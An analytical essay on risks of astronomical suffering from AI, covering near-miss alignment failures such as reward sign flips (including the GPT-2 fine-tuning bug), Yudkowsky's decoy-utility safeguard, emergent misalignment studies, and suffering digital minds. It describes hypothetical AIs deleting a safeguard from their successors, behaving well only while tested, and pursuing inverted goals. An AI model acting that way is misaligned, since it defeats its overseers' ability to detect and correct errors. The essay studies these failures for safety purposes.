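Question 3 identifies civilisations that are mostly happy but have a huge suffering minority. Questions 4 and 5 help explain disagreements. Two researchers who answer question 2 differently may expect different events, or they may expect the same events but weigh suffering differently. Someone building a scheme can use the first kind of disagreement to set probabilities, but the second kind belongs in the values assigned to outcomes.

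Here is how one respondent might answer the first two questions, with invented numbers.

| By 2200 | Probability | Chance that the future is worse than the empty world | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has caused human extinction | 6% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Humans alive, AI permanently in control | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Neither | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.59% |

In the AI Impacts survey, this respondent would probably have answered 10% for extinction or disempowerment. About three quarters of her probability for a future worse than the empty world is in futures where AI hasn't taken over, outside that 10%. She might be thinking of a human dictator, or of a civilisation that fills space with factory farms. She thinks such an outcome is unlikely if AI doesn't take over, but she considers those futures so much more likely overall that they still contribute more than the other two rows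 combined. A survey that only split its worst box would miss most of what worries her.

The surveyors should publish the full range of answers, because a median can hide a worried minority. If 90 of 100 respondents put the total at 0% and ten put it at 5%, the median is 0% and the mean is 0.5%. If the outcome is worth −1,000, a user who weights all respondents equally would subtract 5 points from the expected value, while a user who saw only the median would subtract nothing.

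Tournament organisers have a harder task, because a judge must be able to check the answers to their questions. They could keep the death threshold for a catastrophe and add an alternative: *or at least 10% of people spend five years or more in conditions that most people would consider worse than death*. A judge could apply this to prisons, camps and forced labour without a theory of consciousness. It would cover the 8 billion people in agony, but not the simulated minds, whose suffering a judge has no agreed way to check.

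## How an almost aligned AI could do worse than kill everyone

Trying to align an AI with human values could lead to an outcome worse than extinction if the attempt nearly succeeds. In such a *near miss*, the builders get most of human values into the AI, but the part they get wrong makes the result worse than total failure. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) lists near misses as one of three types of AI outcome that might contain suffering, along with controlled AI that goes bad and AI that nobody controls.

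The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that is supposed to make lives go well needs some way to tell good lives from bad ones.
2. The same information is enough to pick out the worst lives. An AI that can rank futures from best to worst can find either end of the ranking.
3. Which end it aims for may depend on a small part of the design, such as a plus or minus sign.
4. An error in that part leaves the AI's abilities intact, so it would pursue the worst future as skilfully as it would have pursued the best.

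A paperclip maximiser doesn't get past the first step, because its goal doesn't involve how anyone feels. A slight error in the goal might lead it to make staples instead, and a complete reversal would lead it to get rid of paperclips, but neither would give it a particular reason to hurt anyone.

DiGiovanni similarly argues that most possible goals don't involve suffering, so most failed attempts at alignment are unlikely to produce an AI that aims to increase it. But a training process that almost works is more dangerous in this respect, because it makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions.

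Brian Tomasik, who writes about s-risks on his website Reducing Suffering, gives two examples of near misses. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error makes it minimise them. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment. In "MisconfiguredMinds", an AI tries to fill the universe with happy creatures, as people asked it to, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik thinks this second future would contain far less suffering relative to its size, since the AI isn't trying to cause any.

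People make sign errors too. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an emailed security warning that appeared to come from Google. A staff member replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account. The reply was dangerous because it was almost right; as Tomasik points out, a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

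### Yudkowsky's separation principle

Yudkowsky proposes that builders keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. He counts two designs as close if one simple error could turn the first into the second.

He imagines that we could write down a function *V* that gives every possible future its true value. An AI that maximises *V* would be wonderful, but flipping one sign would make it maximise −*V*, which would be the worst thing that could ever happen. An extortionist could also use the description of the worst future to choose what to threaten. So putting *V* inside an AI breaks the principle unless we are certain that the AI will do what we intend with it.

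An obvious fix, which Yudkowsky considers, is to give the AI the goal *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* is a decoy that makes something harmless count as the worst possible event, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number written on it. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of *U*, the AI will cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips.

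The table illustrates this with invented numbers. *V* takes the same values as earlier for flourishing, extinction and permanent misery, and *W* is −1,000 for a universe of decoy paper and 0 for everything else.

| Future | *V* | −*V* | *V* + *W* | −(*V* + *W*) | −*V* + *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Universe of paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent misery | −500 | 500 | −500 | 500 | 500 |
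| Universe of decoy paper | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| **What the AI chooses** | Flourishing | Misery | Flourishing | Decoy paper | Misery |

The decoy works if the error reverses the whole goal, as in the fifth column. But if the error reverses only *V* and leaves *W* unchanged, as in the last column, the AI avoids the decoy and pursues misery.

Yudkowsky also rejects the simple decoy because the AI would probably delete it. An advanced AI may be able to design its own successor, and it will judge designs by its current goal, *U*. Making the decoy paper is terrible according to *U*, but nobody would ever make it unless *W* singled it out. The easiest way for the AI to prevent the paper from being made is therefore to leave *W* out of the successor.

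Suppose the successor has a one-in-a-million chance of being flipped. With *W*, a flip leads to decoy paper, which the AI scores at −1,000, for an expected loss of 0.001. Without *W*, a flip leads to permanent misery, which it scores at only −500, for an expected loss of 0.0005. By its own standards, the AI does better by deleting the safeguard. Any working decoy creates this incentive, because it must score lower than misery to attract a flipped AI, and so an unflipped AI expects to lose more from a flip with the decoy in place.

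Yudkowsky suggests a further patch, in which *W* penalizes some event that we don't care about but that would happen now and then anyway. The AI would then lose some utility by deleting *W*, because its successor would no longer prevent those events. In the example, the AI would keep *W* as long as this loss was more than 0.0005. But the builders would have to set the weights carefully, so that the AI put only a little effort into preventing the events.

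He prefers a more basic solution for early systems, which is never to give them a full description of human values, and above all to leave out what we dislike more than death. He has in mind a "Task AGI", which would carry out limited jobs for its operators and avoid any large effects on the world that they hadn't approved. Its goal wouldn't contain the information needed to identify a hell. If someone removed parts of the goal and then flipped its sign, the resulting AI might destroy the world, but it wouldn't single out any future worse than one full of paperclips.

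Yudkowsky thinks this error deserves special precautions even though a powerful AI is already close to plenty of other disasters. He accepts that any AI strong enough to save the world is one error away from destroying it, just as a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 has a very similar design to one that gives −34. We don't worry about the calculator's design; we just try to prevent the error. He thinks that is probably the best we can do about extinction, because so many errors lead there. Far fewer lead to hell, since an AI has to be aiming at something very specific to produce it. That makes it practical to keep AI well away from hell, and the stakes are high enough to justify doing so even if the chance of it is tiny.

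### One label for "dead" and "worse than dead"

The principle rules out the popular idea of having an early AI learn all human values by studying people. If the AI can work out everything in *V*, it can also work out the minimum of *V*. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that it's hard to see how an AI could learn what people like without also learning what they dislike. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, you have to compare it with being in pain.

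Yudkowsky's partial answer is that humans training an AI on labelled examples of possible outcomes could give the same "bad" label to every outcome in which people are dead or worse than dead. The AI would learn to avoid all of these outcomes without learning from the labels which are worst. Bad outcomes that are still better than death would go into another category, and the AI would notice these and describe them to its operators.

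The same folding makes an outcome scheme misleading, but a planner and an AI use the scale differently. The planner reads the scheme before making a decision, and if it were printed with a minus sign in the wrong place, she would notice that following it would lead to torture. An AI that acts on its scale automatically may have no comparable way to notice the error. It also has less need to distinguish between bad outcomes. If its job is to avoid everything labelled "bad", it can do that without knowing which outcome is worst.

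The AI would need the distinction if it ever had to choose between two bad outcomes. Another of Yudkowsky's readers objects that an AI designed without it wouldn't care whether it got extinction or something worse, and might refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. This is a real drawback, and it grows as the AI makes more decisions alone. The operators of an early system with limited tasks could keep such choices for themselves. If an AI governed a civilisation, using a single label for death and worse outcomes could itself lead to a hell, in which the AI kept people alive in misery because it had no reason to treat that as worse than death.

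A single label also doesn't guarantee that a flipped AI would merely kill everyone. If the AI valued all "bad" outcomes equally, it would presumably choose the easiest one. Killing people is probably easier than keeping them alive and in pain for billions of years, so the label should help. But this depends on the AI really treating the outcomes as equal, and Yudkowsky warns that an error might still lead it to the true *V*.

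### The sign flip in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment

A harmless sign flip has happened in a real system. It occurred while OpenAI researchers were fine-tuning their language model GPT-2, which means training an already trained model further for a particular purpose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiments and the bug.

In one of the experiments, the researchers wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People read each passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. They then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. The researchers had told people to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative,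 even if it was cheerful.

Training a model for a high score alone tends to produce nonsense. In one test without any other constraint, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model's way of writing:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here *r* is the score from the reward model, π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the model in training is 100 times as likely as the original to write something, the penalty is about 4.6β. Strings of repeated words are very unlikely under the original model, so the penalty for writing them outweighs what they would add to the score.

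While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say this would usually produce incoherent text, which makes sense if the flip applied to all of *R*, because the penalty for strange text would become a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two flips cancelled out, so the model still wrote natural English while it was optimised for the lowest score.

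| Score from the reward model | Penalty for unnatural text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Happy, fluent text, as intended |
| Normal | Reversed | Gibberish |
| Reversed | Reversed | Gibberish |
| Reversed | Normal | Fluent text that people rate as badly as possible, as happened |

The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest letting anyone who labels the text halt a training run that has gone wrong, just as Toyota workers can pull an Andon cord to stop the assembly line.

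This incident shows that the middle steps of the near-miss argument can happen in practice. The reward model had learned both what people wanted most and what they wanted least, and a coding error trained GPT-2 to produce what they wanted least. But GPT-2 was a small model with no plans and no way to resist correction. The researchers found the bug, and the only harm was to people who had to read the output. One case also can't show how often such bugs occur, or whether one could get past the checks on a system that its builders were about to trust with real power.

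The "maximally bad" text was also bad only by the standard in the labelling instructions. If the instructions had not mentioned sexual content, the same bug would probably have produced gloomy fiction. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's suggestion, because it shows that what people put at the bottom of the scale affects what a flipped system produces.

Another experiment by Ziegler and colleagues suggests a weakness in the single label. To test their method, they trained a program to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative and used its confidence that a text was positive as the reward. The reward was therefore continuous, although the training data had only two labels. An AI trained with a single "bad" label might similarly become more confident that torture is bad than that painless extinction is bad. A flip would then send it towards torture, even though its training data never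 labelled torture as worse.

### Is slight misalignment worse than complete misalignment?

Tomasik argues that an almost aligned AI could do worse than kill everyone. It is more likely than a paperclip maximiser to create large numbers of creatures like the ones we sympathise with, and those creatures may suffer if something is wrong with its values. He draws the risk of such a near miss as a curve. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the AI at human values, then rises to a peak and falls back to zero with perfect alignment. More research can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

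He also gives a reason why opposing suffering could backfire. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could be created. An AI that minimises suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if its goal flips, it creates a million times as much. So if the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million, giving the AI this goal increases expected suffering.

The same calculation hardly matters for someone who wants more paperclips. Most futures contain almost none, so an AI that minimised paperclips would make little difference. Nor would it matter much to a "positive utilitarian", who thinks only happiness counts, because an AI with the reverse of that goal could achieve it with an empty universe. Tomasik jokingly counts this in the theory's favour. The argument fails in MisconfiguredMinds, where an AI told to create as much happiness as possible fills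 the universe with disturbed minds. The purely negative goal is safest in that case, because it would give the AI no reason to create the minds.

A better moral code can also make things worse if the sign of an AI's values flips. If people persuade the AI's builders that insects matter, and the sign then flips, the AI will torment insects as well.

Tomasik calls the one-in-a-million calculation simplistic and says he has no firm view on whether near misses are worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough of our values to avoid simulating the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate it if that were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and fill the universe with things that feel nothing. His argument for worrying about near misses is strongest for SignFlip and similar errors, where the suffering might be so extreme that even a very small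 probability would matter.

An obvious objection is that the builders would notice reversed goals and turn the AI off, because it would give appalling answers from the first day of testing. Tomasik also lists precautions that would make a flip less likely, such as error-correcting memory, sanity checks, and independent teams that each specify the goal. The GPT-2 bug only partly supports the objection, because the problem was obvious once somebody looked, but nobody looked until training was over. With a much more capable AI, it might be too late by then, or the AI might behave well during tests because it understood that they were tests. A flip could also happen after testing, for instance in an update.

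The error in MisconfiguredMinds would be harder to notice. All the AI's answers about happiness might seem sensible, and the mistake would appear only when the AI started to build new kinds of mind, whose inner lives nobody knows how to check.

A second objection is that most errors would produce something worthless rather than hellish. A large program contains many plus and minus signs, and few of them determine whether the AI likes or dislikes suffering. An error that reversed the reward for trying new strategies, for example, might just stop the AI from learning. In the GPT-2 experiment, two of the three possible sign errors would have produced gibberish, and the researchers got "maximally bad" text only because the bug left the penalty working. The error would also have to leave intact the many other parts an AI needs to take over a galaxy.

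This is a good reason to think that SignFlip is improbable, and Yudkowsky relies on the same point when he calls hell a small target. But it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility, because builders will fix the errors that make a system useless, such as those that make it output gibberish, before they release it. The errors that remain will tend to be those that leave the system fluent and capable, and a wrong sign in its values can be one of them.

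### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So the effect depended on both the flawed code and what giving it to the user implied about the assistant.

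*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to models trained on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, with no example to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general bad behaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

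They looked for that representation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into many *features*, each a direction in the space of possible activity. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training and artificially strengthened each one to see what the model would do. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the normal model, it answered like a comically evil character. When they pushed in the opposite direction in a misaligned model, the misalignment decreased.

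Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. If further training rewards bad advice, the model can most easily produce more of it by becoming more like a character who would give it, and it then takes on the rest of that character's behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features linked to such characters back to web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features in normal models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

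The rates vary a great deal when researchers use ordinary fine-tuning:

- Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that insecure code raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on a general test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. But the effect was uncommon across models from four other families, and the paper cites an earlier finding of 0% for one model, Qwen3-32B.
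- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four models tested, including two larger Qwen models.

Some of this disagreement may come from the way researchers measure the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the rates depend on a small set of questions, which model judges the answers, and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. None of these percentages estimates how likely a near miss is. They count answers that suggest robbing a bank or praise a dictator, and we can't infer from such answers what the model would do if it controlled a galaxy.

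The existence of a "bad character" direction makes one part of the near-miss argument more believable, which is that a small error in a neural network can produce organised bad behaviour rather than a mess. Here a small amount of training on a narrow task produces such behaviour in a model that still speaks fluently and understands what people want. In the steering experiments, whether the model gets better or worse depends on whether the researchers add or subtract a multiple of one direction.

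But the character isn't the opposite of human values. A true −*V* would consistently pursue the worst outcome everywhere, whereas these models play several kinds of unpleasant character, and only some of the time. Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found relate to sarcasm, and the "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend more crimes without making it give more false answers. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven.

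The effect is also easy to undo, at least in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Good health advice worked nearly as well. The training that causes the problem is artificial, too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the criticism that narrow datasets are a poor stand-in for full training, where a model also sees plenty of harmless examples. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tried, misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad.

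Their mixtures also suggest that a near miss could go unnoticed. With only 5% bad data, the model scored 0% for misalignment on the usual tests, but the "toxic persona" feature was already more active. Testers who only read the model's answers would have missed this. Monitoring its internal activity could have given an early warning, but only to someone who knew which feature to watch, as the researchers did.

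Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to come from alignment work. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. The text that the model first learned from already contained villains. This makes emergent misalignment weaker evidence for Tomasik's claim that moving an AI closer to human values brings new dangers, since these models would have learned about cruelty without any alignment work.

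It also makes Yudkowsky's advice harder to follow. He hoped to build an early AI that lacked the information needed to identify a fate worse than death, but a model that has read much of the internet has that information however its trainers label their examples. The trainers can still try to keep it out of the AI's goals, since an AI can know what torture is, as a doctor does, without having any goal that refers to it. But training on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o act like characters it had previously only known about, so in current models it can take little further training to get from knowing about a villain to behaving like one.

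## Suffering as a by-product of what an AI does

An AI can cause vast suffering even if none of its goals concern how anyone feels. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, needs forecasts, labour and materials, and it might get them in ways that involve minds in distress. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap work, and they let the suffering continue because they gave too little moral weight to the people they enslaved.

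This kind of suffering could come from simulations an AI runs to make predictions, from digital workers, or from humans and animals the AI keeps because it still needs them.

### Simulations of people and animals

One way to predict what people will do is to simulate them. If the simulation is detailed enough to be conscious, anything terrible that happens in it happens to somebody. Bostrom briefly discusses this kind of "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala mentions scientific research as one reason to run such simulations. (He also mentions blackmail, but then the suffering would be deliberate.)

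The AI would need a lot of spare computing power, enough data to build realistic minds, and a question that simpler models can't answer. The suffering would then arise in five steps:

1. The AI wants to predict something that depends on minds, such as how a government will react to a threat.
2. A crude model predicts badly, so the AI adds detail.
3. At some level of detail, the simulated minds start to have experiences.
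4. The AI runs the simulation many times, because a single run shows only one way things could go.
5. It leaves the suffering in, because taking it out would cost effort or make the results less accurate.

DiGiovanni gives the example of a civilisation that simulates the evolution of many kinds of life to learn what aliens it might meet and avoid harmful encounters. Each simulation contains many generations of suffering animals. An accurate simulation of Earth's history would contain about as much suffering as there has ever been on Earth, so a handful of them would pass the usual threshold for an s-risk.

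The weakest steps are the second and third, because good predictions often don't need much detail. Weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air, and you can predict that a hungry man will look for food without feeling hungry yourself. An efficient AI would use the crudest model that answered its question, and that model might not be detailed enough to feel anything.

Faithful simulations are also hard to build. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. Yet researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole brain of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, and the result covers only some of the worm's behaviour. A superintelligence could presumably do far better, but the worm example shows that copying a mind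 requires more than enough computing power to simulate its neurons.

Humans might also create simulated people. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses the term "simulants" for digital minds that spend their lives in virtual worlds for somebody's entertainment, art or research. He considers them highly speculative because they meet no obvious need, but he thinks they could turn out to be the largest group of digital minds. Nothing about their role limits how many there can be, whereas people's time limits how many virtual friends they can have.

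### Digital workers

An AI with a large project might build worker robots or split the work among many smaller programs. Sotala points out that if these workers perform best when they suffer, an AI without empathy would have no reason to build them differently. Human societies, by contrast, contain people who object to factory farming and try to reform it.

The distress could come from how the workers learn or from the work itself. To illustrate the first possibility, Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind is an incoherent average of theirs. After the computational equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thoughts resemble dreaming or psychosis, and it takes about another million years of trial and error to make them coherent. Producing one usable worker therefore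 takes the equivalent of about four million years, or 50,000 lifetimes of 80 years. Bradley and Saad don't present Emma as a prediction, and they accept that most such systems might exist too briefly to suffer everything she does.

Developing a worker like Emma takes vastly more computing power than running her, so once she is ready, she is easy to copy. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) shows how quickly distress at work could then add up. If ChatGPT were sentient and suffered in every conversation about an unpleasant topic, the total suffering would be enormous, though no single conversation would seem important to the user.

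Pain looks like a poor way to control software workers. A slaveholder threatens people because he can't change what they want, but an AI that designs its workers can give them the goals it needs. In current machine learning, the "punishment" for a mistake is a number used to adjust the program's settings, and nobody has shown that a low number causes the program any pain.

Suffering would be more likely to persist if it accompanied something useful and was hard to remove. An AI that trains its workers instead of designing each part gets whatever performs well, which could include suffering, just as evolution produced animals that learn from pain. DiGiovanni notes that nobody knows how hard it would be to design minds that do the same work without suffering. Suffering on this scale is unlikely by default if designing such minds is very easy, but some AIs may have no reason to do so if it takes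 real effort.

### Humans and animals that an AI still needs

Miller's comparison with factory farming fits an AI that needs human labour, for example to run mines and power stations until it has good enough robots. Farmers likewise need animals only until somebody can make meat, milk and leather as cheaply without them. While farmers have still needed them, the number of land animals killed for meat has risen from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020, according to DiGiovanni.

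According to an argument from March 2026, if a misaligned superintelligence is going to defeat humanity anyway, a stronger one will probably cause less suffering. A very strong AI could kill everyone within hours or days, whereas a weaker one would have to fight a long war with crude weapons. Afterwards, the strong AI could build whatever it needed from scratch, while the weak one would have to use people.

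The same reasoning applies if training has left the AI with a distorted interest in something like humans. People who want companionship breed dogs into shapes that cause the dogs chronic pain, because they can't make anything else that meets the need. A strong enough AI could make artificial substitutes for humans instead of using real ones. On this view, it is worth delaying an alignment failure until AI is more capable, even if the failure is inevitable.

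The claim about war is plausible, but a war that soon ended in extinction would add little to total suffering. The claim that strong AIs have less use for people is more important, and it depends on several assumptions.

First, the argument holds only if strong AIs don't cause more suffering in other ways. Suppose a weak AI forces all 8 billion people to live in misery for 20 years, until it can replace them, causing 160 billion person-years of suffering. A strong AI that ran a trillion suffering simulations would exceed that total in about two months. Greater ability makes human workers less necessary, but it also makes huge simulations easier to run. The artificial substitutes might be able to suffer too, a possibility already acknowledged in the argument.

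Second, the AI's goal must allow substitutes. If the goal is to keep a billion humans alive, as in the crude instruction in the first section, only real humans can satisfy it, and greater ability would just make the AI better at keeping them alive.

Third, the AI must fail late enough. If the argument is right, suffering rises with capability and then falls, so it is worst in the middle. Factory farming fits the rising part of the curve, since it grew as humans became more capable. Cultivated meat may eventually reduce the number of farmed animals. Nobody knows where the peak would be for an AI, so a delay could move the failure from a safer point into the worst part of the curve.

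Even if all three assumptions hold, a stronger AI is more likely to take over successfully. If waiting makes success five times as likely, the suffering in each successful takeover has to fall by more than 80% before the delay reduces expected suffering. A weak AI that failed might also frighten people into taking precautions. And if an AI wanted humans to suffer, being stronger wouldn't make it cause less suffering. The argument is fairly convincing about how long a victorious AI would use living humans, but it doesn't show that stronger AIs would cause less suffering overall.

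### What has to be true for software to suffer

Simulations and digital workers can add suffering only if software can have experiences, some of those experiences are bad, and an efficient AI has a reason to run such software.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) contains the most detailed expert forecasts on these questions. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They asked only about digital minds with roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare or more. They warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

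*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two positions on whether software can have experiences. *Substrate neutrality* holds that a mind could be made of many materials, including silicon. *Biological essentialism* holds that only living things can be conscious.

In a well-known argument for substrate neutrality, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She would go on thinking and talking as before, so it would be strange if her experiences faded while she insisted that nothing had changed. Biological essentialists can reply that this could happen. The philosopher John Searle holds that a machine could match a human brain's causal organisation exactly and still lack consciousness, because of what it is made of.

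*How to deal with risks of AI suffering* points out that no experiment seems able to refute Searle's view, since his machine would behave exactly like a conscious one. Existing theories of consciousness don't settle the matter either. Most of the prominent ones imply, on some obvious readings, that networks with fewer than ten units are conscious, which hardly anyone believes.

Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned strongly towards substrate neutrality, giving a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle. The median was 73% that someone will ever create one, and 50% that this will happen by 2050. The AI experts thought a digital mind by 2040 was more likely than the professional forecasters did, with medians of 50% and 15%, but seven forecasters are too few to prove much.

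Even if a system has experiences, they might not be bad. It might have something like the experience of seeing red without liking or disliking anything. Fernandez and colleagues note that theorists disagree about whether a mind can be conscious without being able to feel good or bad.

The survey's respondents had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then rate the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years later. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 52 people who answered, 20% expected the total to be negative. The median was 5, slightly positive, and the mean was 4.4. No question in the survey was directly about suffering as a by-product of what an AI does.

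The optimists argued that designers could deliberately make digital minds happy, that happy ones might work better, and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own bad experiences. The pessimists expected companies to neglect welfare, give digital minds monotonous work and train them harshly. Some thought that most of a digital mind's good and bad experiences could occur during training.

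The 20% is a share of respondents, not a probability. The question also covers only the first ten years, and it concerns the net balance of happiness and suffering, so a respondent could answer 6 and still expect a large minority of digital minds to live in agony.

The last condition is that an efficient AI would run minds like these. Some of the survey's respondents doubted that useful work requires experience, much as Hawkins argued that machines without emotions would be simpler and cheaper. Shiller's scores lend some support to this doubt. He rates possible systems on five visible traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and combines the ratings into a score of up to 1. Virtual friends get 0.87, but virtual researchers get only 0.36, because a researcher program doesn't need a personality. The scores measure how much a system looks like a mind, which may be a poor guide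 to whether it feels anything.

Efficiency would not remove experiences that come automatically with planning, learning or social skill. Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital minds humans would create intentionally in the first ten years. Many respondents said almost none, many said almost all, and a smaller group said about half. If digital minds arise by accident, their makers may not notice. Fernandez and colleagues consider four combinations of whether AIs are conscious and whether society believes they are, and judge the worst to be conscious AIs that society thinks aren't conscious. A misaligned AI might know that its workers were conscious and keep using them anyway, because it gave that fact no weight.

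### How many minds could suffer at once

The number of digital minds in distress at any moment is

N = (C / c) × s × d

where *C* is the computing power available, *c* is the computing power that one mind needs, *s* is the share of computing power used for such minds, and *d* is the share of those minds in distress. Researchers measure computing power in FLOP/s, roughly the number of arithmetic steps per second.

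For *C*, Shiller suggests that the world's AI chips might provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050, and in his worked example people use 0.1% of this for digital minds. For *c*, some of Caviola and Saad's respondents assume that a digital mind needs about as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody has a good estimate of *d*, so suppose it is 10%.

All the chips together could then run 20 billion minds. The 0.1% share could run 20 million, and 2 million of those would be in distress.

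The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Factor | Starting value | Range | Minds in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^23 to 10^27 | 10,000 to 100 million |
| Computing power per mind | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 to 10^18 | 2 million down to 2,000 |
| Share used for such minds | 0.1% | 0% to 50% | 0 to 1 billion |
| Share in distress | 10% | 0% to 100% | 0 to 20 million |

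The low figure for computing power is Shiller's estimate of what 1% of the world's electricity could support with current chips, and the high figure is what a trillion brain-sized minds would need. The figure of 10^18 per mind also comes from his worked example. The 50% is a guess at what a misaligned AI might do if it relied on digital workers.

The share of computing power used for such minds is the largest source of uncertainty in this table. It can be zero, if software can't feel or nobody has a use for software that does, while a high share produces the table's largest number. The share matters even more for the average than for the typical case. If there is a 99% chance that it is 0.1% and a 1% chance that it is 50%, the average is about 0.6%, and the unlikely case accounts for more than four fifths of that. Shiller finds a similar pattern when he estimates numbers from the possible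 uses of digital minds. His median for 2050 is about 1.3 billion, but his mean is about 12 billion because it includes unlikely futures with huge numbers of simulants and virtual employees.

Many of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected faster growth. Assuming again that the first digital mind arrives by 2040, their median answer was that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within 5 years and a trillion within 10. Others expected this to take centuries or never happen. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, a trillion minds would need 50 times the total computing power in Shiller's 2050 figure. Respondents who expected such fast growth were partly counting on more efficient programs, which would lower *c*.

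The formula counts minds at one moment, which could be misleading if some run very fast. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that a digital mind could conceivably fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. But the total amount of experience should be about the same, because a mind that runs 1,000 times faster should also need about 1,000 times the computing power. The same chips could run 20 million minds at human speed or 20,000 of the fast ones.

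Two million minds in distress would be a moral disaster, but far short of astronomical suffering. Even the billion in the table is small compared with the 70 billion land animals that people kill for meat each year. To exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, an AI would have to run such minds for an extremely long time or build computers far beyond Earth. If it spread through the galaxy, its computing power could grow by many more orders of magnitude than the table allows, and *C* would replace *s* as the largest source of uncertainty.

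## Suffering inflicted on purpose

An AI that causes suffering as a by-product has no reason to cause more than its project requires, but an agent that uses suffering as a threat, or wants it for its own sake, may have a reason to make it as bad as possible. DiGiovanni thinks few agents would have such a goal, but notes that most of the ways it could arise have precedents.

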